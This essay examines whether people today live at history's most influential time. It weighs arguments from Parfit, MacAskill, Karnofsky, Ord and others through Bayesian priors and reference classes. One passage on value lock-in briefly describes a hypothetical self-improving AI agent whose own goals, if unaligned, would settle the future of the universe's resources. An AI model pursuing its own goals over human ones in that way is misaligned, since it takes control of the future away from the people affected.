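# How to respond to the claim that we live at a turning point in history

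## The claim and the possible responses

Many people have believed that their own time would decide the course of the world. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history," a claim he had made more briefly in 1984. He argued that science and technology had changed the world faster over the previous two centuries than ever before, and would soon let people transform themselves as well as their surroundings. In his view, if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. He went further in a 2015 talk at Oxford, saying that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, since people could now end everything that might have followed.

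MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collected these statements and remarked that Parfit asserted the claim in his books without arguing for it. MacAskill stated it more exactly as the hinge of history hypothesis, which is that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. This is somewhat bolder than Parfit's wording, which referred to the next few centuries.

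A much older example comes from China in the third century BC, when Li Si, a minister of the state of Qin, urged his king to destroy the rival lords and unify the world. He called this "the one moment in ten thousand ages" and warned that if the king let it pass, the lords would recover and form an alliance that nobody could conquer. MacAskill quotes the speech to illustrate how much larger events look when they are close. But Li Si was right about a good deal. Eno (2010) recounts in *The Qin Dynasty* that the wars of conquest began in earnest in 230 BC, took nine years, and ended almost 500 years of political fragmentation. Eno supposes that even people who announced the end of the old order were thinking of a generation or two. Li Si's career also depended on his advice. He was a man of humble origin who had come to Qin to seek his fortune, and he became prime minister after the conquest.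 In his speech he combined an accurate forecast with a boast about ten thousand ages that nobody could check, and used both to demand war.

### Four claims that travel together

Modern versions of the claim are bundles too. It helps to take out four statements and look at each alone:

- A great change is coming.
- This is the most influential time there will ever be.
- People alive now can affect how things turn out.
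- They should act at once.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *The "most important century" blog post series* that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, because advanced AI could greatly speed up science and technology. He calls AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future "transformative AI". A reader objected on a web forum that "transformative AI is coming this century" and "this is the most important century" are very different claims. Even if AI brings a revolution as large as the industrial one, there may be several more of that size before a stable civilisation spans the galaxy, in which case a later century may matter more. The reader thought the number of remaining revolutions could change the probability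 that this century is the most important by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but would make little difference to what anyone should do now.

Karnofsky agreed that the claims differ, and he gave them different probabilities. In *Call to Vigilance* (2021), he put the chance of transformative AI arriving this century at about two in three. Elsewhere in the series, he gave a 15 to 30% chance that this is the "most important century" "in one sense or another". He kept the superlative in the title because he thought a milder phrase would not convey how strong the claim was. He also defended the superlative itself by arguing that if AI automates research, one century could hold as many events as people are used to from many centuries. This argument concerns what happens after the technology arrives, so it needs separate evidence. Faster progress in AI makes transformative AI more likely, but it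 doesn't show how many other great changes will follow.

Whether people can affect the outcome depends partly on what "important" means. In the ordinary sense of the word, a period can be the most important in history even if the people in it are helpless. MacAskill avoids the word and instead uses "influentialness", which is how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so the measure depends on what people can know at that time. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped humanity's whole future but had no way of knowing it. That person lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time, but not at an influential one, because nobody could have deliberately turned resources into good results.

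MacAskill's measure closes most of this gap by definition, but not for every individual. He points out that even if this is the most influential time ever, a farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities that make it so. He therefore prefers to speak of the influence of a person at a time. Calling a generation the most influential also ranks it without specifying how much influence it has. It might have only slightly more than the others, and all of them might have little.

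The step from "people can affect the future" to "they should act at once" fails most often in practice. Karnofsky claims both that significant events are coming and that people living now have a chance to make a huge difference to those who come later, *if* they can understand the situation well enough to find helpful actions. He calls that a big "if", because many of the things people could do might make matters better or worse, and it is hard to say which. Similarly, a bystander at a road accident can affect what happens to someone with a spinal injury, but that doesn't mean he should lift the person, which could make the injury worse.

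Strong action can also be right when the grander of the four statements are false. One commenter on an animated version of *The Most Important Century* asked whether it would affect anyone's choices if this were only the 17th most important century. For most choices it would not. A vaccine against a likely pandemic, for example, would still be worth having. MacAskill replies to this kind of objection that rank does matter for one decision, whether to spend resources now or pass them on. If a later time that resources can reach is more influential, a person who cares about the far future has a reason to send them there, however influential the present is.

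### Two worldviews behind the strongest versions

MacAskill knows of two views of history that might lead someone to claim that we live at the hinge of all history. Both assume that everyone's interests count equally, whenever they live, and that most of what matters lies in the very long-run future, because civilisation could last for billions of years. Someone who does not share these impartial and longtermist premises may still accept that a great change is coming, but has much less reason to call it the hinge of history.

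The first picture is the time of perils, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1994 described a progression that many planets might go through. Intelligent life discovers the laws of nature, learns that it can use them to save and take lives on a vast scale, and suddenly makes devices that can alter a world. Some civilisations limit what they do and survive the period, while others perish. On Earth the period would have begun with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens would soon add to the danger. It would end within a few centuries, either because people have become wise enough to handle their technology or because they have spread to other planets and no single disaster can reach them all.

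MacAskill explains that this picture supports the hinge of history hypothesis only if three conditions hold. First, the danger must be higher now than it will be later. Otherwise, some later and more dangerous time matters more. Second, the danger must eventually fall. If it stays high for ever, civilisation probably will not last very long, and preventing extinction today loses most of its enormous value. Third, people must be able to reduce the danger. He notes that an unusually high risk nobody can reduce would interest historians but would not help anyone decide what to do.

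The second picture is value lock-in. On this view, a technology is coming that will let whoever is alive at the time maintain their values indefinitely and so control the broad course of the future. MacAskill associates it chiefly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the dangers of advanced AI. They envisage an artificial agent that can improve its own intelligence, use each improvement to make more, and perhaps within days or weeks surpass all of humanity combined. What happens to the resources of the accessible universe then depends on human preferences if people have aligned the agent with human values, and on the agent's own goals if they have not. Karnofsky (2021), in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, describes a related possibility in which a highly stable civilisation spreads over the galaxy, with "locked in" values that persist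 for billions of years.

Rulers wanted to fix the future long before modern technology. When Li Si's king had finished his conquests, he took the title of First Emperor. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, his successors were to be called the second, the third, and so on for ten thousand generations. Puett's *The Creation of Empire* discusses this account and warns that nobody can verify it. The numbering stopped at the second emperor. This is weak evidence against the modern view, whose supporters rely on machines that could do what dynasties could not. But it does mean that a ruler's intention to fix the future is little reason to expect success, so the modern view depends on whether its proposed mechanism would work.

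The two pictures also have different time scales. In the time of perils, influence could be spread over several centuries, which fits Parfit's words. In the lock-in picture, nearly all of it falls within a few decades or a century, and MacAskill finds it astonishing that this short period should be about now. The practical aims differ too, since someone motivated by the perils picture will want to keep humanity alive, while someone motivated by lock-in will care at least as much about whose values prevail.

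### What a listener can do

There are roughly five responses to a claim of this kind.

- Dismissal: treat the claim as no reason to change any plans. MacAskill judges the hypothesis quite unlikely, though he thinks there are fairly strong reasons to regard the present as unusually influential.
- Urgent action: commit money, effort or force now, and accept high costs, because the chance will not return. This was Li Si's advice.
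- Vigilance: take whatever robustly good actions are available today, meaning those that help or at least do no harm on any plausible view of what is happening, and prepare to take important ones later. Karnofsky proposes this in place of the usual call to action.
- Saving resources for later: invest money, or bring in more people who share one's aims, so that better-informed successors can do more. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century*, an introduction to Karnofsky's series from a careers advice organisation, includes a pointer to this school of thought, "patient longtermism".
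- General resilience: strengthen things that help in many emergencies, such as food stocks, hospital capacity and backup power. These pay off in part even if the particular claim is false.

A person can combine several of these responses, and a government almost has to. The choice depends largely on which of the four statements one accepts. People who expect a great change but see no way to steer it will lean towards resilience. Those who think it can be steered but do not yet know how have a reason for vigilance. Saving makes most sense to people who expect later generations to have better opportunities or judgement. Urgent action needs the most support, since it requires a chance to affect the outcome, an action that probably helps, and a real disadvantage to waiting.

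### Overreaction and complacency

A listener can err by overreacting or by being complacent. Overreaction means giving up more, or doing more harm, than the knowledge of the time justified. Complacency means doing less than that knowledge justified. Later events don't affect either judgment. A family that insures its house for thirty years has not overreacted if it never has a fire, and a drunk driver is reckless even if he gets home safely.

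These errors of action often begin with errors of belief. The climate scientist Mann (2025) warns against such errors, writing that people need neither dismiss nor exaggerate the climate threat to justify concerted action. He recalls his colleague Stephen Schneider's remark that, with climate change, "end of the world" and "good for you" are "the two lowest-probability outcomes". But people's actions don't always follow from their beliefs. Someone can be sure of doom and do nothing useful about it, and a city in an epidemic can commit both errors of action in the same week by closing every park and forgetting to check the hospitals' oxygen supply.

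To judge a response by the knowledge of the time, one needs a way to say how far that knowledge supported the claim. Bayes' rule provides it, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

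Suppose a smoke alarm sounds at night in a flat where a fire breaks out on one night in 10,000, so the prior odds of a fire are 1 to 9,999. The alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and on 1% of nights without one, because of steam or a failing battery. The Bayes factor is therefore 95 ÷ 1 = 95. Multiplying the prior odds by this gives new odds of 95 to 9,999, which is a probability of 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or slightly under 1%. A fire is nearly a hundred times more probable than it was before the alarm sounded, but the alarm is still almost certainly false.

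Suppose the sleeper then smells smoke, which is 100 times more probable if there is a fire than if the alarm is false. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives 9,500 to 9,999, which is close to even. This second multiplication is legitimate only because the smell is new evidence. A neighbour who bangs on the door because she heard the same alarm would have done so with or without a fire, so the Bayes factor for her banging is 1 and the odds don't change.

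Before the sleeper smells any smoke, the chance of a fire is just under 1%, but getting up to look takes a minute and could save a life. A sleeper who looks and finds only steam has not overreacted. One who goes back to sleep is complacent, even though he will wake up unharmed about 99 times in 100. One who starts throwing furniture out of the window because of the alarm alone has overreacted, even if the flat does burn down that night.

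## Setting a starting probability

The sleeper with the smoke alarm could set a prior by counting past fires, which broke out in the flat on one night in 10,000. Nobody can count turning points in history that way, because there can be only one most influential time, most of history may still lie ahead, and people disagree about which past times would have been candidates. So the prior has to come from a general rule about what to believe before looking at the details. Such rules have produced priors ranging from one in a million trillion to one in twenty.

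People often apply a rule of this kind without noticing. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggests that when people call a claim too wild to believe, they usually have some simple way of looking at it that makes it very improbable. For example, a founder who says her company will be the next Google needs a lot of evidence, even though she may have good arguments, because there are perhaps millions of start-ups and hardly any become as successful as Google.

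### The base-rate argument

MacAskill turns this reaction into an argument with two premises. One is the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. Under it, people who set aside everything they know about their own position should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone who ever lives. If n people ever live, the chance of being among the m people with the most of some quality is m/n. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing about his own sense of humour should put the chance that he is one of the 100 funniest at 1 in 54,000.

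The other premise is that a vast number of people will live if humanity survives the next few centuries. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, that makes ten thousand trillion people (10¹⁶). If 0.1% of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars each supported that many people, the total would be a trillion trillion (10²⁴).

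MacAskill suggests reading "among the most influential people ever" as "among the million most influential". If a trillion trillion people are to come, the prior probability of being one of that million is 10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. He compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is one in a hundred million, about the chance of winning a lottery.

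Few people would dispute the m/n rule for someone who knows nothing else. But a comedian who fills theatres in Glasgow knows more than that, and so does anyone who knows what century it is. MacAskill accepts that evidence can raise a low prior, though he thinks the evidence here is too weak and the conclusion "fishy". How strong the evidence has to be, however, depends on the prior.

MacAskill's argument resembles the doomsday argument, in which people infer from their early position in history that humanity will probably end fairly soon. He avoids that inference by also accepting the self-indication assumption, which says that anyone who exists should give more weight to possible worlds with more people in them. The two principles together cancel the doomsday argument but leave open whether people alive now are unusually influential.

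### When nobody knows how many people there will be

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit left open whether people would survive the next few centuries, whereas MacAskill's hypothesis assumes they will, since it describes a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars. Anyone who knew that MacAskill's version was true would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction, because they would know it was a very long way off. Mogensen instead proposes saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone who fears extinction this century can accept.

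The prior would stay low despite this change if we could simply divide one by the expected number of centuries. MacAskill did roughly that in his 2019 blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an early version of the article. He supposed a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, which gives an expected million centuries, and took one in a million as the prior for the present one. In March 2020 he added a correction, saying that the prior is 1/n only on the condition that civilisation lasts n centuries.

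Dividing 1 by the expected number of people can give the wrong starting probability. Suppose the host of a party has one favourite guest, and a guest thinks it equally likely that the party has 10 guests or 1,000. The expected number is 505, so this shortcut would give her a 1 in 505 chance of being the favourite. Her chance is actually the average of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, which is slightly over 1 in 20.

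Mogensen applies the same reasoning to the future. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, counted in millions. If N turns out to be n, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is 1/n. Averaging over all the possible values gives

prior = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

where E stands for the expected value. This is never smaller than 1/E(N), and it is far larger when very small and very large values of N are both fairly likely.

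In his example, there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation. To complete the calculation, suppose that a trillion trillion people follow in the other 90% of cases.

| Case | N (millions) | Probability | 1/N | Probability × 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This generation is the last | 7,700 | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A trillion trillion people follow | 10¹⁸ | 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

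The total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 77,000, and the 90% of cases with a long future add practically nothing to it. Dividing by the expected number would have given roughly one in a million trillion, which is more than ten trillion times smaller.

This defeats the step from a huge expected population to a tiny prior, but it doesn't make the hypothesis likely. One in 77,000 is still low, and it depends entirely on the 10%, which Mogensen assumes for the sake of the example. It also comes from the cases in which there is no future left to influence. The last 7.7 billion people are certain to include the million most influential people still to live, because nobody comes after them. The chance of being among the million most influential *and* having a trillion trillion successors is still about one in a million trillion. In his correction, MacAskill says that this combined claim is the one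 to discuss, since people who believe in the time of perils or in value lock-in should think it probably true if humanity acts wisely this century.

The self-indication assumption complicates this further. A guest who accepts it should think her invitation more likely came from the bigger party, and weight the two cases by 10 and 1,000. Her chance of being the favourite is then exactly 1 in 505, the same as the shortcut gave. So Mogensen's figure holds only if someone's 10% probability that this is the last generation already includes any such adjustment.

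One might defend the low prior by comparing people alive today with past generations instead of future ones. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that people deciding whether to spend or save can't send anything to the past, so they have to compare the present with the future. The comparison with the past doesn't help MacAskill much either, because he thinks influence has been rising and people now have more of it than any earlier generation.

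Toby Ord is a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival. In the comments on the 2019 post, he raised what seems to me the hardest problem for the low prior.

A century in which humanity has a real chance of dying out, or of permanently locking in its values, is an obvious candidate for the most influential one. A tiny prior that this century is the most influential therefore implies a tiny prior for either danger. Someone could then conclude from arithmetic alone that engineered plagues almost certainly won't end humanity this century, which Ord found suspicious. One could avoid this conclusion by supposing that the danger is real but nobody can reduce it, or that humanity won't last long in any case. MacAskill has accepted that his prior commits him to some choice of this kind, at least until he looks at the evidence.

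### People who live early

Buck Shlegeris (2020) argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that most of the surprise in living at such a time comes from living so early, which we already know we do. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion are still to come, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion, yet everyone who expects a long future accepts that they are. About a tenth of those 100 billion are alive today, so living in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising as living this early.

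The starting probability then depends on how likely early people are to be influential. Early on, a single disaster can still reach everyone, as in the time of perils. When the economy is small, a given sum is a larger share of it. One person can also communicate with almost everyone else at once, whereas a message would take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. And some things can happen only once, so if humanity dies out in one century, its survival can't depend on what happens in a later one.

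MacAskill accepts much of this, and says that we should greatly raise our probability for the hypothesis because present civilisation is small. He gives little weight to the simpler point that early people have more future ahead of them, because the first person has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person. He also points out that the early period could be long, so that someone born in the year 5000 would also be early. People may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and mostly within the solar system for a good while after that.

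Shlegeris thinks that if being early is so improbable, people should suspect that they aren't early. Humanity may have no long future, or we may be living in a computer simulation of an early period. Either possibility would make the far future a weaker reason for acting now, but neither is a reason to think that people who really are early have little influence.

### From one in ten million to one in a thousand

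Karnofsky tries to work out a figure for each century, and begins with the case against himself.

1. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. That is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and the prior that this is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.
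2. Karnofsky himself talks about a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. That means tens of millions of centuries, so the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.
3. But human civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and people have already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. He thinks it reasonable to expect them to launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100,000 years, which is 1,000 centuries. Or one might give a 10% chance to a launch within the next 100 centuries. Either way, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for that launch.

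He admits that the 15 to 30% he gives to the "most important century" is still about 100 times the prior. Dividing the figures gives 150 to 300 times.

Most of the increase in the starting probability comes from asking which century will contain the launch, instead of which century is the most important. The most important century could be any of tens of millions, but the launch has to come before the civilisation it creates, and probably well before most of those centuries. The replacement makes sense if the launch is what matters most. It also relies on Karnofsky's judgement that people will probably manage a launch. Someone who gives only a 1% chance to a launch in the next 1,000 centuries should give each of those centuries a 1 in 100,000 chance.

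Karnofsky writes that the "wildness" of such claims was probably the biggest single reason he doubted them for many years. He argues in *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* (2021) that the alternatives are strange too. Even if people take 100,000 years to start spreading through the galaxy, rather than starting this century, the two dates are almost the same moment in the galaxy's history, and people alive today would still be among its earliest intelligent life. Someone who rejects both views has to say that humanity's descendants will never spread through the galaxy, which is also a bold forecast. This is a good reply to someone who dismisses the claim for sounding strange, but it gives no reason to pick this century over any other in the next 100,000 years.

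His other argument, in the post *This Can't Go On*, is about economic growth. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and he estimates that it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about another 8,000 years. MacAskill similarly calculates that an economy growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years and after 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So growth has to slow at some point, and people now live in an exceptional period.

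MacAskill calls rapid progress the strongest argument for thinking the present unusually influential, because people are more likely to discover a decisive technology when they are inventing things quickly. He reasons that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years or so. Dividing 10% evenly among 100 centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is also Karnofsky's figure. This puts the two writers much closer together than a starting probability of one in a million trillion would. They disagree mainly about whether anything distinguishes this century from the other 99.

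### Counting how long people have tried

Another kind of prior comes from Laplace's rule of succession. In the classic example, someone knows nothing about astronomy except that the sun has risen on each of the last n days. If they initially considered every possible daily chance of sunrise equally likely, the rule puts the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow at 1/(n + 2). More generally, if something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens within the next k is k/(n + k + 1).

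Tom Davidson adapted this method to AI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run at the time. He imagined a person who went into isolation when people began trying to build AI. Each year this person learns how long those people have been trying, how much they have invested, and that they have not yet succeeded. Davidson called the resulting probabilities semi-informative priors. As Karnofsky reports them, his best guesses for artificial general intelligence, a category that includes Karnofsky's transformative AI, were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The ranges were 1 to 18% for 2036 and 5 to 35% for 2100.

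The plain sunrise formula gives higher numbers. Counting from 1956, people had tried for 65 years by 2021, so the chance of success would be 15 ÷ 81, or 19%, by 2036 and 79 ÷ 145, or 54%, by 2100. But the formula assumes an even chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a hard problem. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the results fall to 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Davidson's extended version also measures effort in researchers' time and computing power. Both have grown so fast that the coming decades will contain a large part of all the effort made up to that point.

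These priors are designed to exclude evidence about what AI systems can do. They are a starting point as of 2021, and a person using them in 2026 has to add everything learned about AI itself. They also greatly reduce the evidence needed for one of Karnofsky's claims. Moving from 20% to his figure of two in three by 2100 takes a Bayes factor of only 8, whereas moving from 1 in 1,000 to the 15 to 30% he gives to the "most important century" takes a factor of roughly 180 to 430.

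Ord used the same rule for a pivotal event such as extinction or value lock-in. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so if no such event has happened yet, the chance of one this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to measure history in lives, because far more people are alive in some centuries than in others. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which makes the chance about 1 in 20. He favours a variant of the rule that halves both figures.

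MacAskill replied that the result depends on when one starts counting, which could be at the origin of mammals or the start of the information age. He also thought the rule goes wrong for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person in history, even if she knew billions would follow. Ord answered that he would apply the rule only where the future population is very uncertain or an early event rules out later ones, as with extinction but not physical strength.

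### Choosing a reference class

Ordinary forecasts raise the same difficulty. A family estimating its flood risk can use records for the whole country, the valley or its own street. The street is most like the family's house, but its records may cover only twenty years. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference-class problem, and for turning points in history the choice greatly changes the starting probability.

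| Claim | Rule | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| A given person is among the million most influential of a trillion trillion | MacAskill: equal chances for everyone | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| A given person is among the million most influential still to live | Mogensen: average of 1/N, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 |
| A pivotal event happens this century | Ord: sunrise rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 |
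| This century is the key one for launching a galaxy-wide civilisation | Karnofsky: even chances over 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 |
| A pivotal event happens this century | Ord: sunrise rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 |
| Artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100 | Davidson: years and effort without success | 1 in 5 |

Much of this spread exists because the rows concern different claims, so it makes sense to settle first which claim a decision depends on. Most decisions depend on a claim about a particular event, such as a pandemic in the next few decades. Rank in influence matters mainly for the choice between spending and saving. For that choice, MacAskill considers a restricted hypothesis that covers only the people of the next thousand years. If there are 100 billion of them, the prior for being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, which is ten trillion times higher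 than the figure in the top row.

Even after we settle which claim we are assessing, we still have to choose a reference class. Ord's two figures for the same event differ by a factor of 100 only because he measured time differently. The choice also matters for economic growth, which has held fairly steady at a few percent a year over the last 200 years. That makes a sudden explosion look unlikely. But over the whole of economic history, growth has mostly accelerated, and Karnofsky cites one projection of that longer trend that reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He thinks the steady period may be a "blip". We can't tell from the growth figures alone whether it is a blip or a lasting change.

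We can at least test a rule against past events. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that a rule like MacAskill's would have given almost no chance to people reaching the Moon so early in a very long history. Ord's rule errs the other way, giving only a 1 in 2,001 chance, when measured in centuries, that humanity would have got this far without a pivotal event. He conceded that this "reflects poorly on the prior".

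Someone who can't choose between rules may prefer to take a weighted average of them. The result then tends to depend mostly on the highest figure. For example, giving Ord's 1 in 20 a weight of 10% yields about 1 in 200, even if the other rules give practically zero. MacAskill replied that one should first adjust the weights to account for the 2,000 centuries in which nothing pivotal happened, and Ord agreed that this might lessen or remove the effect. If rapid growth is the reason for choosing a high prior, it can't also be used as evidence, because that would count it twice.

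MacAskill's estimate was less extreme than his formula implies. After allowing for growth and for how early in history we live, he put the chance that this is the most influential time at 0.1 to 1%, and called the range "very made-up and very unstable". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he now relied less on the assumption that the present is nothing special. In his experience, studying how a particular trend works, such as the early spread of the coronavirus or the growth of AI, had given better predictions, though he had checked this only informally. He also said that investment in AI was making a one-time shift from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which makes the next five to ten years unlike other decades. He acknowledged that skilled forecasters did not share many of his views.

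The choice of prior can matter more than the evidence. Suppose two people agree that the evidence has a Bayes factor of 100. The one who started at a probability of 1 in 1,000 is now at about 9%, which is enough to justify a good deal of precaution. The other started at 1 in 100 million and is now at 1 in 1 million.

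## Judging whether the arguments are strong enough

The rule that improbable claims need stronger evidence is older than any attempt to put numbers on it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1748 that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He concluded that nobody should accept testimony of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Carl Sagan popularised a shorter version in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence."

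The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had by then worked out what "extraordinary" has to mean. In the 1810s he imagined a witness who tells the truth nine times out of ten. Someone draws a ball from an urn of 1,000 numbered balls, and the witness reports number 79. The prior probability of that number was only 1 in 1,000, yet the witness is 90% likely to be right, because a false report could have named any of the 999 other numbers. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness reports the white one, the prior is the same, but the probability that he is right is only 1 in 112, because whenever a black ball is drawn, the only false report he can make is "white".

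The Bayes factors explain the difference. A report of 79 is about 9,000 times more probable if 79 came out than if it didn't, while a report of white is only 9 times more probable if white came out. So evidence is extraordinary when it would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false, even if it is undramatic. A claim becomes more likely than not only when the Bayes factor exceeds the prior odds against it, which were 999 to 1 in both of Laplace's cases.

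### A factor of ten million

MacAskill calculates that if the hinge of history hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 100 million, raising it to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. Under reasonable assumptions, a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 is conventionally considered "decisive".

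He says the case for the time of perils or for value lock-in consists of informal arguments. These generally don't rest on data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms, and when he wrote in 2020, few outside critics had examined them in depth. He could not see why they should count for much more than one good trial, let alone 3 million times as much.

MacAskill's footnote mistakenly gives the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability that the hypothesis is false given the evidence. That ratio is the odds after the evidence. In the smoke alarm example, it is 95:9,999, whereas the Bayes factor is 95. The mistake doesn't affect his calculation. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 means raising the odds from 1:99,999,999 to 1:9, which takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million.

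That number is easier to reach when evidence comes in independent pieces, because their factors multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each have a combined factor of about 14 million. Fifteen independent reasons for the hinge of history hypothesis would be hard to find, though, because a few writers produced most of the arguments and share many assumptions.

### Why the conclusion is fishy

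MacAskill's second objection doesn't depend on the exact prior. He asks the reader to imagine two deals from a supposedly shuffled pack of cards. In the first, the cards come out in a jumbled order. The prior for that exact order was about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but anyone who looks at the table should believe the cards came out that way. In the second, the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit. The prior was just as small, but now the observer should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack.

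The deals differ because only the perfect order has a reasonable explanation besides luck. If the dealer forgets to shuffle a new pack one time in 1,000, this explains the perfect order far better than luck does. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when there is an alternative explanation of this kind, and he thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is fishy because people who reason badly could easily come to believe it.

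MacAskill gives two reasons to expect bad reasoning about whether we live at a turning point. First, present events are salient, so they seem more important than past events, which people take for granted, or future ones, which involve technologies and institutions nobody has seen. The second reason is confirmation bias. MacAskill includes himself and Parfit among those who want the world to do more to prevent human extinction. It would help their cause if other people thought the danger was high, even if it were low, so they may overstate the case without noticing.

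It's also flattering to think that one's own generation matters most, and Laplace showed how much less we might trust a witness who has an interest in what he reports. In his example, a witness who tells the truth 90% of the time says that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers. The probability that 79 was drawn is 90% if he has no reason to favor any number, but under 2% if he has bet on 79 and names it in half of his false reports.

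But people who dismiss an alarm have motives too, since dismissing it lets them keep their plans and their money and avoid looking foolish. Bias is therefore a reason to give less weight to opinions on both sides and look harder at the evidence behind them.

### How ordinary evidence can be very strong

Xu's *Strong Evidence is Common* shows how easily a person can supply evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 10 million, the factor MacAskill asks for. When someone asked Xu his name, he said "Mark Xu". He generously puts the prior odds that a given person has that name at 1 to a million. After hearing his answer, the listener would probably have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence showed the same name. His answer therefore had a Bayes factor of 20 million.

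This works for the same reason as the report of number 79. Someone giving a false name would be very unlikely to choose "Mark Xu". One commenter on the post said he would be much more suspicious if Xu had called himself Lee Kuan Yew, after Singapore's first prime minister, because someone might have other reasons to give that name. Another commenter, Marcello Herreshoff, pointed out that there is a limit to how sure even good evidence can make us. If one person in 1,000 carries a perfectly forged licence in someone else's name, no licence can make us more than 99.9% sure who its owner is. He thought it was often easy to show that an outlandish idea deserves attention, but much harder to become nearly certain of it.

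A claim that merely announces a turning point is more like the report of the white ball. If one age in five produces people who sincerely and wrongly make that announcement, its Bayes factor can't be more than 5. Specific observations can be much stronger evidence. A stranger shouting in the street about a plague tells us very little, but if three hospitals separately find the same unknown virus in their patients, that is hard to explain unless a new disease is spreading.

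Yudkowsky's 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle* is about choosing a prior so small that no evidence could overcome it, which is the opposite mistake to credulity. It uses a version of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous payoffs. A stranger claims to have the power to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The main character thinks it absurd that he could affect so many people, so he gives the claim a probability of one in a googolplex.

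The stranger then tears open the sky to prove his powers. The character still refuses to believe that he can save so many people, because he thinks it is always more likely that his neurons have misfired. A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute shows him simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. He rejects these too, because if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex of people. He is now using a belief about his own unimportance to overrule physical measurements.

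Yudkowsky thinks that less extreme priors are no such obstacle. He very loosely estimates a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ that the 100 billion people who have lived so far would be responsible for 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. Overcoming this takes about 226 bits of evidence, where each bit is a factor of 2. Looking at a jumbled pack of cards on a table provides roughly that much. Yudkowsky argues that if we take our experiences at face value, looking around a room is enough to show that we are among the first people on Earth. That refutes the claim that nobody could ever learn such a thing. It takes a further argument to show that early people can decide what happens to the rest.

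He also has advice for someone who has given a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then meets evidence that seems to favor it by a factor of 10¹⁰. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, but it would be silly to stop there. People with sensible priors should hardly ever be in this position, so anyone who is should check whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the prior was far too low.

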